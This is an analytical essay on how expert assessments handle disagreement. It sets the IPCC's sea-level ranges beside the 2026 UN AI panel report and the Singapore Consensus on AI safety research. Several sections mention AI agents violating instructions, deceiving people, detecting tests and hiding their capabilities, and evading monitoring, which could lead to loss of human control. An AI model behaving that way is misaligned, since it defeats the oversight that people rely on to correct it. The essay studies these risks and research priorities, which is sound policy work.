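Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) used the sea-level range as a central example in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science*. They accepted that consensus had been valuable while the IPCC was establishing that people were changing the climate. But they argued that once governments believed this, governments also needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out or play down. When authors have to agree, the easiest way to handle a physical process they disagree about is to set it aside. The resulting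 range reflects only what the models include, so it looks more certain than the science is.

They recommended that the IPCC give as much weight to observations, theory and evidence from the distant past as to models. They also suggested that it use formal surveys of individual experts' judgements where models were poor, which would have shown how much the experts disagreed about the ice sheets.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the sea-level chapter, replied with four colleagues in *Science* in 2008. They correctly pointed out that the report had openly stated what it could not quantify, which weakens any suggestion that its authors hid the danger. The report also included an example of what faster ice flow might add to sea-level rise. Consensus may not have been the main cause of the omission either. If no adequate model of the ice existed, a lone author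 would have been freer to guess but would have had no better estimate to print.

But the reply doesn't address how the range reached its readers. The authors had reason to expect that people would quote the numbers and drop the heading. A survey of experts would have given the press a second number to quote, and it could have covered the outcomes the models left out. It would have had the weaknesses Narayanan and Kapoor see in estimates of AI risk, since the experts would have been judging something without precedent in modern records. Still, ice sheets follow known physics and have collapsed before, so the experts would have had rather more to base their estimates on than people estimating AI risk do.

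In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with what had happened since and concluded more broadly that climate scientists tended to underestimate change, for example in sea level. They attributed this to the culture of science, in which researchers value restraint and scepticism and expect more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one. Raising a false alarm also risks more embarrassment than being too cautious. If this is right, a group that negotiates a text will tend to settle nearer the mild end of its members' views than the middle. Oppenheimer was a co-author, so the paper does not independently confirm his earlier argument.

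The IPCC's most famous mistake, by contrast, made Himalayan glaciers appear to be melting far faster than they were. In January 2010 its leaders admitted that a paragraph in the 2007 volume on impacts had relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were retreating and when they would disappear. The mistake is a counterexample to the idea that everybody in climate science avoids drama. It is weaker evidence about negotiated text, because the paragraph was deep in a 938-page volume and never reached the summary that governments approved.

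Temperature also fits the theory poorly. In the 15 years up to 2012, the planet's surface warmed more slowly than most climate models had simulated. Brysse and colleagues could answer that they claim only a tendency, which allows for exceptions. But a tendency is hard to test with a handful of projections that the researchers picked themselves, all from one field and many of them related. The sea-level case supports the narrower conclusion that authors who must agree on a range may omit whatever they can't agree to quantify. The omission can make the range too low, as it did for sea level, or too high if the omitted process would have slowed the change.

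### A range and a separate tail

The IPCC changed its rules in 2010 and 2011, mainly because of the glacier error. It invited the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review its procedures. Hicks and Ward date the council's report to 31 August 2010. According to Skea, the IPCC then introduced a procedure for correcting errors, changes to its management, a policy on conflicts of interest and a communications strategy. The IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures at a session in Kampala in November 2011.

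The IPCC's error procedure applies only to mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available to them. It doesn't allow a finding to be updated because of new research or a different judgment of the evidence. If the authors and reviewers can't agree on whether something is an error, or how to correct it, the IPCC can publish a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claim and leaves the dispute to a later assessment. The 2007 sea-level range would not have qualified as an error, because it contained no mistake and the later evidence about ice would have counted as new knowledge.

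The remedy for sea level came instead through the uncertainty guidance, which also responded to the council's recommendations. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report the improbable outcomes at either end of a distribution, called its tails, because these can matter most when the consequences would be severe or irreversible. They reserved low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and told authors to explain carefully why they included them. Authors should therefore no longer omit a finding about a disaster because the evidence is weak, but they should label it clearly.

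The 2021 report applied this to sea level by giving a main range for each emissions scenario and, separately, a high-end case for rapid ice loss. RealClimate (2021) quotes the sentence on the high-end case, and the ranges are in the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*.

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main range, lowest to highest emissions | 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s | 28 to 101 cm by 2100 |
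| Rapid ice loss | Left out of the range, with an example that adds 10 to 20 cm | A separate case "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150", for very high emissions |
| Probability of rapid ice loss | None, "cannot be excluded" | None, "cannot be ruled out" |

The two main ranges are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 range is a "likely" range, with up to a third of the probability outside it, while the 2007 range was meant to leave out a tenth.

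The IPCC declined to say how probable rapid ice loss was in both 2007 and 2021, but in 2021 it did say how far the sea could rise if it happened. A planner can now use the main range for a seaside car park, which the council can rebuild, and the 2 m case for a nuclear power station, which has to stay dry for a century. She can decide how much to spend on protection based on how much damage a flood would do, even if experts don't agree on a probability.

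The 2021 report gave "deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" as the reason for the separate case. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a US government website, defines deep uncertainty as a situation where experts can't agree on key processes or can't predict them with confidence. That definition covers both disagreement and ignorance, so a minister can't tell from the label which one she is dealing with. But she can infer from it that more of the same modelling may not narrow the range.

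Public bodies have kept the two parts separate when passing the figures on. NZ SeaRise, which publishes projections for the coast of New Zealand, offers "medium confidence" scenarios up to 2150 and "low confidence" ones, which it calls "extreme, but plausible", up to 2300. But when it quotes the IPCC's sentence to explain the low-confidence scenarios, it writes that 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" without repeating there that this applies to very high emissions. This could lead readers to overestimate the risk, whereas readers in 2007 underestimated it.

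This format would also suit the AI report, whose range for progress includes both tails but gives the middle no extra weight, although the OECD's interviews had pointed to the middle. The 2007 sea-level range had the opposite fault, since it covered the middle and left out a tail.

### How the evidence on AI differs

When the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, physicists had known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and there were long temperature records. The IPCC now struggles to cover all the literature. Al Khourdajie reports that the first assessment cited the equivalent of 60% of the climate studies in a major database, and the sixth only about 15%. The AI report also has plenty of papers to cover, but few of them bear directly on loss of control, and many of the relevant experiments are less than three years old. On some questions the field also lacks shared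 methods. Velasco and colleagues borrow the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "pre-science" for a stage at which researchers have many competing theories and no common ground rules. AI as a whole is past that stage, since researchers agree on how to train a model and how to score it on a test, but research on whether a future model would escape human control is probably still in it.

Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, a finding about the chance of loss of control in the next decade would most likely rate as "limited evidence, low agreement". The AI report could not then give the finding a confidence level, let alone a likelihood, but it would have to explain the governing factors and the "key indicators", which are close to the cruxes it has yet to identify. The report could adopt this part of the IPCC's method at once, without its authors agreeing on anything more than they do now.

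International AI risk reports could not adopt the IPCC's timetable. The IPCC's two main review rounds alone normally last 16 weeks. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 89 days (less than 13 weeks), so AI could have passed the draft's figures before the reviewers had finished. The whole cycle takes far longer, and governments can delay it further. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN negotiations, reported that governments still could not agree on a timeline for the seventh assessment in late 2025. Many wanted the main volumes in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts. Velasco and colleagues note that the UN's panel on AI reports every year because AI capabilities can change fundamentally within months.

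Much of the evidence on AI also belongs to the companies that build it. Only the developer can examine an unreleased model, and outsiders often see only as much of a released one as the developer allows. In climate science, anybody with a thermometer can check part of the temperature record, and many countries run their own satellites and tide gauges. Oil companies also have an interest in the field's findings, but the IPCC does not depend on them for measurements.

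The IPCC's rules on sources would exclude some of the available evidence on AI. They give priority to peer-reviewed work. Authors may use industry reports if they check the quality themselves, and reviewers must be able to see any source that isn't public. Authors may not use blogs or personal communications. A company's published safety tests could qualify, but a result that its researchers described in confidence could not, and neither could many of the web posts in which AI researchers first report their findings. Under these rules, Bengio could hardly have written his January 2025 note about o3, which relied on test results that OpenAI had only just announced.

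Perhaps the deepest difference between the IPCC's reports and the AI report is their subject. The atmosphere obeyed the same laws in 2021 as in 1995, so each decade of measurements added evidence on the same question, and the IPCC could word its findings more firmly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a thorough study of a 2024 model may reveal little about its successor, which can have different abilities and faults. The AI report's claim that "current systems" lack the capabilities for loss of control therefore covers new systems each year, and much of the evidence for the previous year's claim no longer applies.

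## Two agreed texts on AI: the UN panel's report and the Singapore Consensus

In July 2026, two international groups published texts on AI that they described as a consensus. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote a general assessment of AI's benefits and risks. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials produced the second Singapore Consensus, a list of the safety research they consider most important. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, so neither text comes from a rival school of thought to the International AI Safety Report. Comparing them with that report mainly shows what overlapping groups of experts will sign under different rules.

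### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote in August 2025. The resolution provides for one summary report a year, based on existing research, and for thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they may not cover military uses of AI.

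The UN Secretary-General proposes the 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The resolution does not contain the words "consensus" or "disagreement", and it does not specify how the panel should decide what to publish or what a member who objects can do. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the co-chairs and vice-chairs had to work out the rules of procedure without guidance from governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed dissenting notes before the panel existed, but the panel's first report contains none.

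The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", a duty the General Assembly had not given it. This wording is close to paragraph 8 of the International AI Safety Report's rules, but it lacks the instruction to explain where and why experts disagree.

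Outsiders mostly expected the panel to fulfill the first half of that mandate. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) described global technical consensus as the panel's aim and a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms.

### "The minimum we all agree on"

According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Ressa said when presenting the report with Bengio on 1 July 2026 that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, she said, and everything in the report had met that standard. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

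In writing, the panel set a lower standard for agreement. Its disclaimer states that the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The disclaimer suggests that not all 40 members agreed with every finding.

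The panel doesn't define "broad consensus", so the phrase can cover very different levels of agreement. Suppose a report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five. If the 200 rejections are spread evenly, two members reject each finding and 95% of the panel supports it. But if members tend to reject the same findings, ten could have 20 opponents each, half the panel, while the other 90 have unanimous support. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, but a minister would want to know whether the findings on loss of control were among the ten.

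The members also had very little time. Ressa said they had never worked together before their appointment in February and that they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The IPCC gives reviewers longer than that to comment on a single draft. Some members may not have had time to check sections outside their own fields, in which case the disclaimer reflects caution more than dissent.

The panel members' agreement still has some value, because a government will struggle to dismiss a finding as the view of a rival bloc when a scientist from its own country helped to write it. The members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part.

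### Control in the two reports

The UN panel's report came out five months after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report and covered much of the same evidence on control.

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of loss of control | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No definition, but one passage refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents" |
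| Whether current systems have the capabilities | They do not, but they are improving | No statement |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention | No mention |
| The panel's or authors' own view of the risk | "Uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | It "grows significantly" as AI systems gain agency |
| Probability or date | None | None |

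The panel is much firmer about safeguards. It states in its summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are "lacking". It adds that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that there is growing evidence of agents already violating them. According to the panel, current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control.

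Forty people could agree on these sentences because they concern what researchers can currently do, and even someone who thinks an escape is very unlikely can accept all of them. Ressa said at the launch that control "is not guaranteed", but that is compatible with both a 0.1% and a 90% chance of disaster, so a minister who reads it still doesn't know how worried to be.

The panel does indicate that the risk is growing. It writes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. According to the panel, this feedback loop makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. But the panel gives no starting probability, so the risk could be growing from 1% to 2%, for example, or from 30% to 60%.

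Some of the firmness in the panel's report comes from vague wording. In the summary, reliable control methods are "lacking", while in the governance chapter they are "underdeveloped", which could mean that they exist but need work. The report also doesn't define loss of control, so a reader could count a case where an agent deletes a customer's files against instructions before somebody switches it off. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes this case. The panel defined the term only in September, in its short assessment of the Hugging Face breach.

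The omissions also cast doubt on Ressa's description of the report as a floor. The text would be a lower bound on the members' concern if negotiation had removed only the most alarming claims, but the panel also left out the main reassuring points from February: that some experts consider loss of control implausible, that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities, and that models in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

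Perhaps no member of the panel held the sceptical view. The agreed text would then accurately describe what the members think but be a poor guide to views in the field. The General Assembly asked for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines, but not for a range of views on AI risk. The IPCC tries to include a range of scientific views when it picks authors. Alternatively, the panel may have had sceptics who accepted the sentences about safeguards and didn't insist on more. A minister can't tell which of these happened, though it greatly affects how much weight the text deserves.

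The panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include productivity, jobs, the environment and the misuse of chemical and biological technologies, but not loss of control. The panel calls these examples, so it isn't formally claiming confidence about everything else. But a reader who sees AI's energy use on the list and not loss of control could easily think the panel is confident about loss of control.

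The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report agree on control, but their agreement is weak confirmation of either. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for its passage on loss of control and other alignment failures, and Bengio helped to lead both. A minister therefore shouldn't treat the UN text as a second, independent reading of the evidence. The panel also claims that people increasingly observe AI deception in practice. This may well be right, but the panel cites a 2024 survey of the research, which can't show what happened in the following two years.

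### A firm past and an undated future

On the pace of AI so far, the panel had better evidence than Bengio and colleagues had used in February. It writes that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and supports this with two measures:

- An index that combines about 40 benchmarks rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.
- The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

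In the summary, the panel widens the second figure to a doubling time of four to seven months. Over two years, tasks would become about 11 times longer at the slow end of that range and 64 times longer at the fast end. The February report had projected only the slow end, so the UN text is more useful to a minister who has to plan.

The panel is less helpful about the future. It describes three stages. In the short term, AI models get larger and early agents take on real tasks. In the medium term, AI becomes capable of causal reasoning and developers combine it with robots. In the long term, agents improve themselves and there is "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel mentions that shortages of energy and good data hamper progress, but none of its stages is a plateau, which Bengio and colleagues had included among their possibilities for 2030.

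The panel commits to an eventual outcome but gives no dates or probabilities for the stages. Events therefore can't prove it wrong, since people can always say that the long term has not arrived yet. An expert who expects self-improving AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2150 could both sign the text.

The panel also leans towards progress when it describes the research engineering tests that Bengio and colleagues had treated as mixed evidence. It reports that AI agents beat people on the two-hour tasks, but for the eight-hour tasks it says only that success rates fall, leaving out that people did better. It adds that AI has improved since, so the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair point about an old test.

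At the launch, co-chair Ressa expressed more certainty than the report, saying that the pace "is accelerating" and leaving out the word "potentially". The other co-chair, Bengio, stressed uncertainty more than the text does. He told reporters that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty of future development, then explained the dispute much better than the report does. He said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, and that he knew of no evidence for this but companies could hit a wall the following month. Others expect the exponential trend to continue, he said, and many fear that AI will speed up AI research, which some people in companies thought might be as close as 18 months to two years away. He said that he was agnostic and that decision-makers needed policies that would work in any of these scenarios.

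A journalist at the briefing therefore learned much more about researchers' disagreement over the pace of AI than an official who only read the report would have. The briefing covered the main positions and what one of the co-chairs thinks of them.

### Disagreement about the economy

The panel did report disagreement about AI's economic effects, giving forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude. Conservative estimates are that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates are that GDP will be 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero.

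In a footnote, the panel infers that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI. Researchers had asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters for estimates under different scenarios of AI progress. The vast majority of the disagreement remained within each scenario. If the experts had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, assuming the same scenario should have brought their estimates together.

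This is more than any edition of the International AI Safety Report offers on loss of control, because it explains why the experts disagree and supports the explanation with data. The explanation also conflicts with what Bengio said at the launch, that economists usually come to different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI will go. Bengio and colleagues had given much the same reason in February. The two explanations may apply to different periods, since the forecasts in the footnote run only to 2030, and whether AI will do nearly all valuable work probably matters more after that. But officials advising a minister on what would settle the dispute would give different answers depending on which report they had read.

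The panel also used the phrase "some experts" in a passage on elections, where it reported that others contest whether AI-enabled interference took place. Its procedure therefore allowed it to describe the dispute over loss of control. Economists can draw on published forecasts in comparable units, and the panel may have thought the estimates of AI risk were too poor to print, but it could still have described the positions in words.

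### The charge of smoothing

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They accused the panel of presenting "a smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreement as well. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from someone who wanted the panel to succeed.

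Tucker and colleagues argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions should be expected to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it makes contested views visible. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions and release records of its deliberations. Where members disagree, the panel should set out the competing views and the basis for each, and express confidence in calibrated language, as the IPCC does.

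Their criticism holds for the panel's treatment of loss of control, though they don't use that example. They name no scientific dispute that the panel smoothed over, which makes their charge harder to check, and they don't mention the economics section, where the panel did much of what they ask. They also appeal to the panel's mandate, but the General Assembly never required the panel to document disagreement. The panel set that standard itself when it described its mandate, so the lack of a formal requirement is little defense.

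At the launch, a reporter had compared the panel with the IPCC and asked Bengio whether it should make recommendations. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Experienced people had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that governments will edit the findings, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the content. But it does not address disagreement among the scientists themselves. Ressa did address this, and she described a negotiation that builds towards the centre, which is roughly the process that Tucker and colleagues object to.

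The separation is also less clean in the text than in Bengio's account. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". It suggests that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. These recommendations are mild, and most readers will probably agree with them. But the panel's mandate was to describe scientific disagreement and avoid prescribing policy, so it is odd that it was firmer about the need for new laws than about what experts think of loss of control.

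Disputes about independence matter more for an agreed text than for one that describes disagreement. A suspicious reader can judge the reasons if a report gives them for several positions, but she has to trust the people who wrote it if it gives only their conclusion. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and that it does not publish its members' interests. Members have to disclose these to the UN, but the resolution does not require anyone to make them public. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

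They also ask why the panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some prominent members study, and much less to the harms of existing systems. An agreed text hides any disagreement among members about what to emphasize, as well as any disagreement about facts.

The United States had already objected to the panel's selection. According to the Inquirer, a US representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Two of the 40 members are American. A government that rejects the selection process can reject everything the members agreed on without saying which findings it thinks are wrong.

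The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can change its approach before its next annual report, which is scheduled for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The September assessment was an improvement in one respect, because the panel said what it would not predict and readers could see where the agreement stopped.

### The Singapore Consensus

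The contributors to the Singapore Consensus asked what researchers should study and mostly avoided the question of how likely disaster is. Singapore convened the first meeting in April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of the three lead writers, describe the result as a complement to the International AI Safety Report.

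The contributors come from 13 countries and speak as individuals. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. The 14-member steering committee includes Bengio, well-known American and Chinese researchers, the head of an industry body and an official from Singapore's technology regulator. Companies therefore have a bigger role than in the International AI Safety Report, where they comment on a draft that others wrote.

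This group includes people from many countries and employers, but its range of opinion is probably narrower. Someone who thinks the whole field of AI safety research is a distraction would have had little reason to travel to a meeting about it, so the agreement doesn't show that AI researchers in general share these priorities.

In 2025 the contributors divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. A year later, they updated this list for recent developments, such as the spread of AI agents. They also added a fourth area, the resilience of society, because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. From the updated list, Casper and Mindermann single out three needs as critical:

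- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material;
- making open-weight models safe, since anyone can download and alter them, and they are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
- developing tests and controls that still work when an AI system resists oversight.

The third is where the consensus comes closest to addressing loss of control. The contributors want tests that work even if a model detects that it is being tested and hides its capabilities. They also want ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems, and clear red lines for capabilities that could undermine human control. These proposals are specific enough for a research funder to act on. The UN panel described many of the same problems, but its findings would be harder to turn into a list of projects.

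The contributors did make some factual claims. Casper and Mindermann write that AI behaviour that undermines control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and they call it an early warning of loss of control. Someone who regards this behaviour as an artefact of contrived laboratory tests would find it hard to agree. But Casper and Mindermann do not estimate how likely the warnings are to prove justified.

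For the 2026 edition, the contributors also agreed on ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence for these principles varies considerably, and that research on groups of interacting agents is still at an early stage. They also acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This is awkward for a list of research priorities, because it means that some of the harm comes from companies not using existing research. Casper and Mindermann call for stronger incentives and accountability, although they describe the text as "not a policy document".

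The Singapore Consensus is not very open about disagreement. Its summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" without stating how many contributors had to support a priority or which proposals divided the meeting. As with the UN panel's report, readers can't tell a unanimous item from one that a third of the participants disliked.

### Why people who disagree about danger can agree on research

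Research priorities are easier to agree on because research can be worth paying for at very different levels of risk. The minister from earlier faces a possible escape that would cost 100 billion pounds and can prevent it for 20 billion. Suppose a research project could establish for certain whether the escape was coming. Without the project, she either pays the 20 billion or accepts an expected loss of 100 billion times the probability of an escape, whichever is cheaper. Once she has the project's result, she pays the 20 billion only if the escape is coming.

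| Probability of an escape | Expected cost without the research (£bn) | Expected cost with the research (£bn) | Value of the research (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 97% | 20 | 19.4 | 0.6 |

An expert who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 97% would both want her to fund the project if it cost 500 million. The sceptic has more to gain, because the research might reveal a danger that the sceptic had been ignoring, while the worried expert would be protected anyway. The project is worth its cost on these numbers for anyone whose probability lies between about 0.6% and 97.5%.

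That range is also the main weakness of this kind of agreement. If a minister learns that 100 experts want her to fund the project, she can infer only that each expert's view probably falls within it. Because real research is less conclusive than this imaginary project, the range would be narrower in practice, but still too wide for her to know whether to buy the precaution.

The argument works less well for research on safeguards. Suppose a different project cut the cost of the precaution from 20 billion to 10 billion. This would save the minister 10 billion if the risk is 97%, but nothing if it is 2%, because she would still rather accept an expected loss of 2 billion than pay 10 billion. Experts who disagree about the danger should therefore find it easier to agree on tests than on safeguards that are useful only against an escape.

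Casper and Mindermann get around this partly by choosing research with several uses. They argue that worries about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so companies would benefit from solving these problems whatever they think of catastrophic risk. For example, better monitoring would help prevent loss of control, but it would also help stop an agent from deleting a customer's database, which matters even to an engineer who considers loss of control science fiction. They also write that sharing much of this research "serves every party at little to no competitive cost".

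Adding an item to a list is even easier. Casper and Mindermann group the priorities by policy area, such as cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control, and describe the most urgent research in each, but they don't say how a funder should divide money among the areas. Two contributors could both sign the list and still disagree about how to spend 500 million, with one putting most of it into loss of control and the other into protecting children.

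The list could still help with the dispute over loss of control. Some sceptics are counting on monitoring, and the contributors want research on whether monitoring works against a system that tries to evade it. The results could change minds on both sides, as long as each side said beforehand which results would do so.

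## The arguments for agreed findings and for reported disagreement

Contributors to the Singapore Consensus could agree on research because they didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. An assessment has to address that question, so when its writers disagree, they must either describe the dispute or negotiate wording they can all accept. Scholars of science advice were arguing about this choice long before anyone assessed AI, mostly over climate change, medicine and genetically modified (GM) crops.

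### The case for describing the dispute

The argument has four premises:

1. Experts who know the evidence still give different answers.
2. A single sentence that they will all sign has to blur some of those answers or leave them out.
3. The right decision depends on what the sentence blurred or left out.
4. Policymakers can use a description of the dispute.

Andy Stirling, who has studied science advice and served on advisory committees, defended all four in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. His evidence that experts differ comes from 63 studies of what energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many of the studies looked confident when read alone, because they gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none. But results differed by many orders of magnitude across the studies, and the ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that a minister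 could have cited the science for almost any ranking of them.

The premise about the single sentence is weaker than it looks, because an assessment contains many sentences. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, writes that groups seeking consensus often settle for the "lowest common denominator". The philosopher John Beatty adds, in a conference abstract on the IPCC, that consensus there means only that no one openly objects, so readers can't tell how much the members agree. But in 2021 the IPCC's authors agreed on a main range for sea-level rise and a separate high-end case, which kept the extreme outcome in an agreed text. *The Limits of Consensus* describes a real danger, but authors can reduce it if their rules encourage them to report extremes.

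Stirling relies mainly on experience to support the claim that policymakers can use such descriptions. In 1999 he and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked policies on GM crops, and how each ranking depended on the adviser's assumptions. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use". When he finally presented them to the cabinet minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, she immediately saw the value of having the alternatives laid out. This is one minister's reaction, as remembered by the person whose work she praised, so it doesn't show that policymakers in general would find such descriptions useful.

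His other example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons. But the committee also votes, so the public gets a decision along with the disagreement, whereas an AI assessment leaves the decision to somebody else.

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, made a similar case in *The voice of science*, a 2011 column in *Nature*. He argued that scientists would serve politics better by setting out the plausible interpretations than by forcing themselves to speak with one voice. Stirling also wants experts to state the assumptions each view depends on, which he calls "plural and conditional" advice. Bengio's 2025 finding on the capabilities for active loss of control, which depends on the pace of AI progress, meets this standard. The statement "Some experts consider it implausible"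 falls short because it leaves out the assumptions behind that view.

### A decision that one figure hides

Arithmetic can help show whether the decision depends on the missing views. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 billion and fully prevents a loss of £100 billion. The minister equally trusts three groups of experts, who put the chance of the loss at 0.1%, 5% and 30%. She should buy the safeguard if the chance is above 10%, because the expected loss is then more than the price.

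| Figure in the report | Expected loss without the safeguard | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 5% | £5 billion | Does not buy |
| Mean, 11.7% | £11.7 billion | Buys |

If the minister wants to minimise expected cost and trusts the groups equally, the mean is the right figure. But one group can easily distort it. If the most worried group raised its estimate from 30% to 90%, the mean would rise to 31.7% while the median stayed at 5%. An assessment team that suspects exaggeration therefore has a reason to prefer the median, even though here it would lead her to the wrong decision.

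Now suppose she could find out which group is right before she decides. She pays the £10 billion only if it is the 30% group, and otherwise accepts an expected loss of £0.1 billion or £5 billion. Her expected cost is

(0.1 + 5 + 10) / 3 ≈ £5.03 billion.

Without the research, her best option is to buy the safeguard for £10 billion, so the research is worth up to about £5 billion to her, provided the loss can't happen while she waits. If a report gave only "11.7%", she would buy at once, without learning that two of the three groups consider the safeguard a waste of money or that research could save her half the price. If it gave only "5%", she wouldn't learn that one group's estimate is three times her threshold.

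Disagreement matters less at other prices. All three groups would buy a safeguard that cost less than £100 million, and none would pay more than £30 billion. If every policy under discussion fell outside those limits, an agreed sentence would be just as useful to the minister and quicker to read.

The example also depends on her trusting the groups equally. Resources' *The Cooke Method* summarises an article by the risk consultant Willy Aspinall, who argues that forcing a consensus in complex situations can be counterproductive and that it is better to quantify the uncertainty. The method he recommends gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. It suits volcanoes, Aspinall's field, better than AI catastrophes, because volcanologists can test themselves on past eruptions. For AI, the test questions would have to be about something else, such as benchmark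 scores, and someone who predicts those well may be bad at predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

### The case for agreed findings

An official who has to justify a regulation needs a fact to cite, such as "AI systems can detect when they are being tested." "Some experts expect a loss of control" is less useful because it is only a fact about what experts believe, and an opponent can cite the experts in the same report who disagree. Defenders of agreed findings say that assessors are supposed to settle such matters as far as the evidence allows, because they have read the evidence and the official hasn't.

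*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) helps explain why assessors may avoid making judgements. Governments expect advisory committees to be neutral and useful, but useful advice requires judgements about goals and values, which threaten neutrality. Assessors who describe every position protect their neutrality but leave the judgement to officials, who usually have less knowledge and less time.

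Readers can also choose the view that suits them. In the example, a finance minister who wants to save £10 billion could accurately quote the 0.1% group, and an interior minister who wants a bigger budget could just as accurately quote the 30% group. Sarewitz (2004) described this problem in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, years before his column. He wrote that science supplies the parties to a controversy with their own bodies of "relevant, legitimated facts", and that technical means do not resolve political disputes. If he is right, a list of expert camps gives each party its facts in a more convenient form. An agreed finding could at least remove some of those facts from dispute, as the IPCC's finding on human influence did.

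Stirling thinks that single answers are easier to manipulate. Somebody who influences the one figure in a report can influence the decision, and readers may never notice, whereas pressure on a published range of views is easier to see. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, reports the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson's observation that opponents can also discredit claims of consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree. A single dissenter does much less damage to a report that already describes the disagreement.

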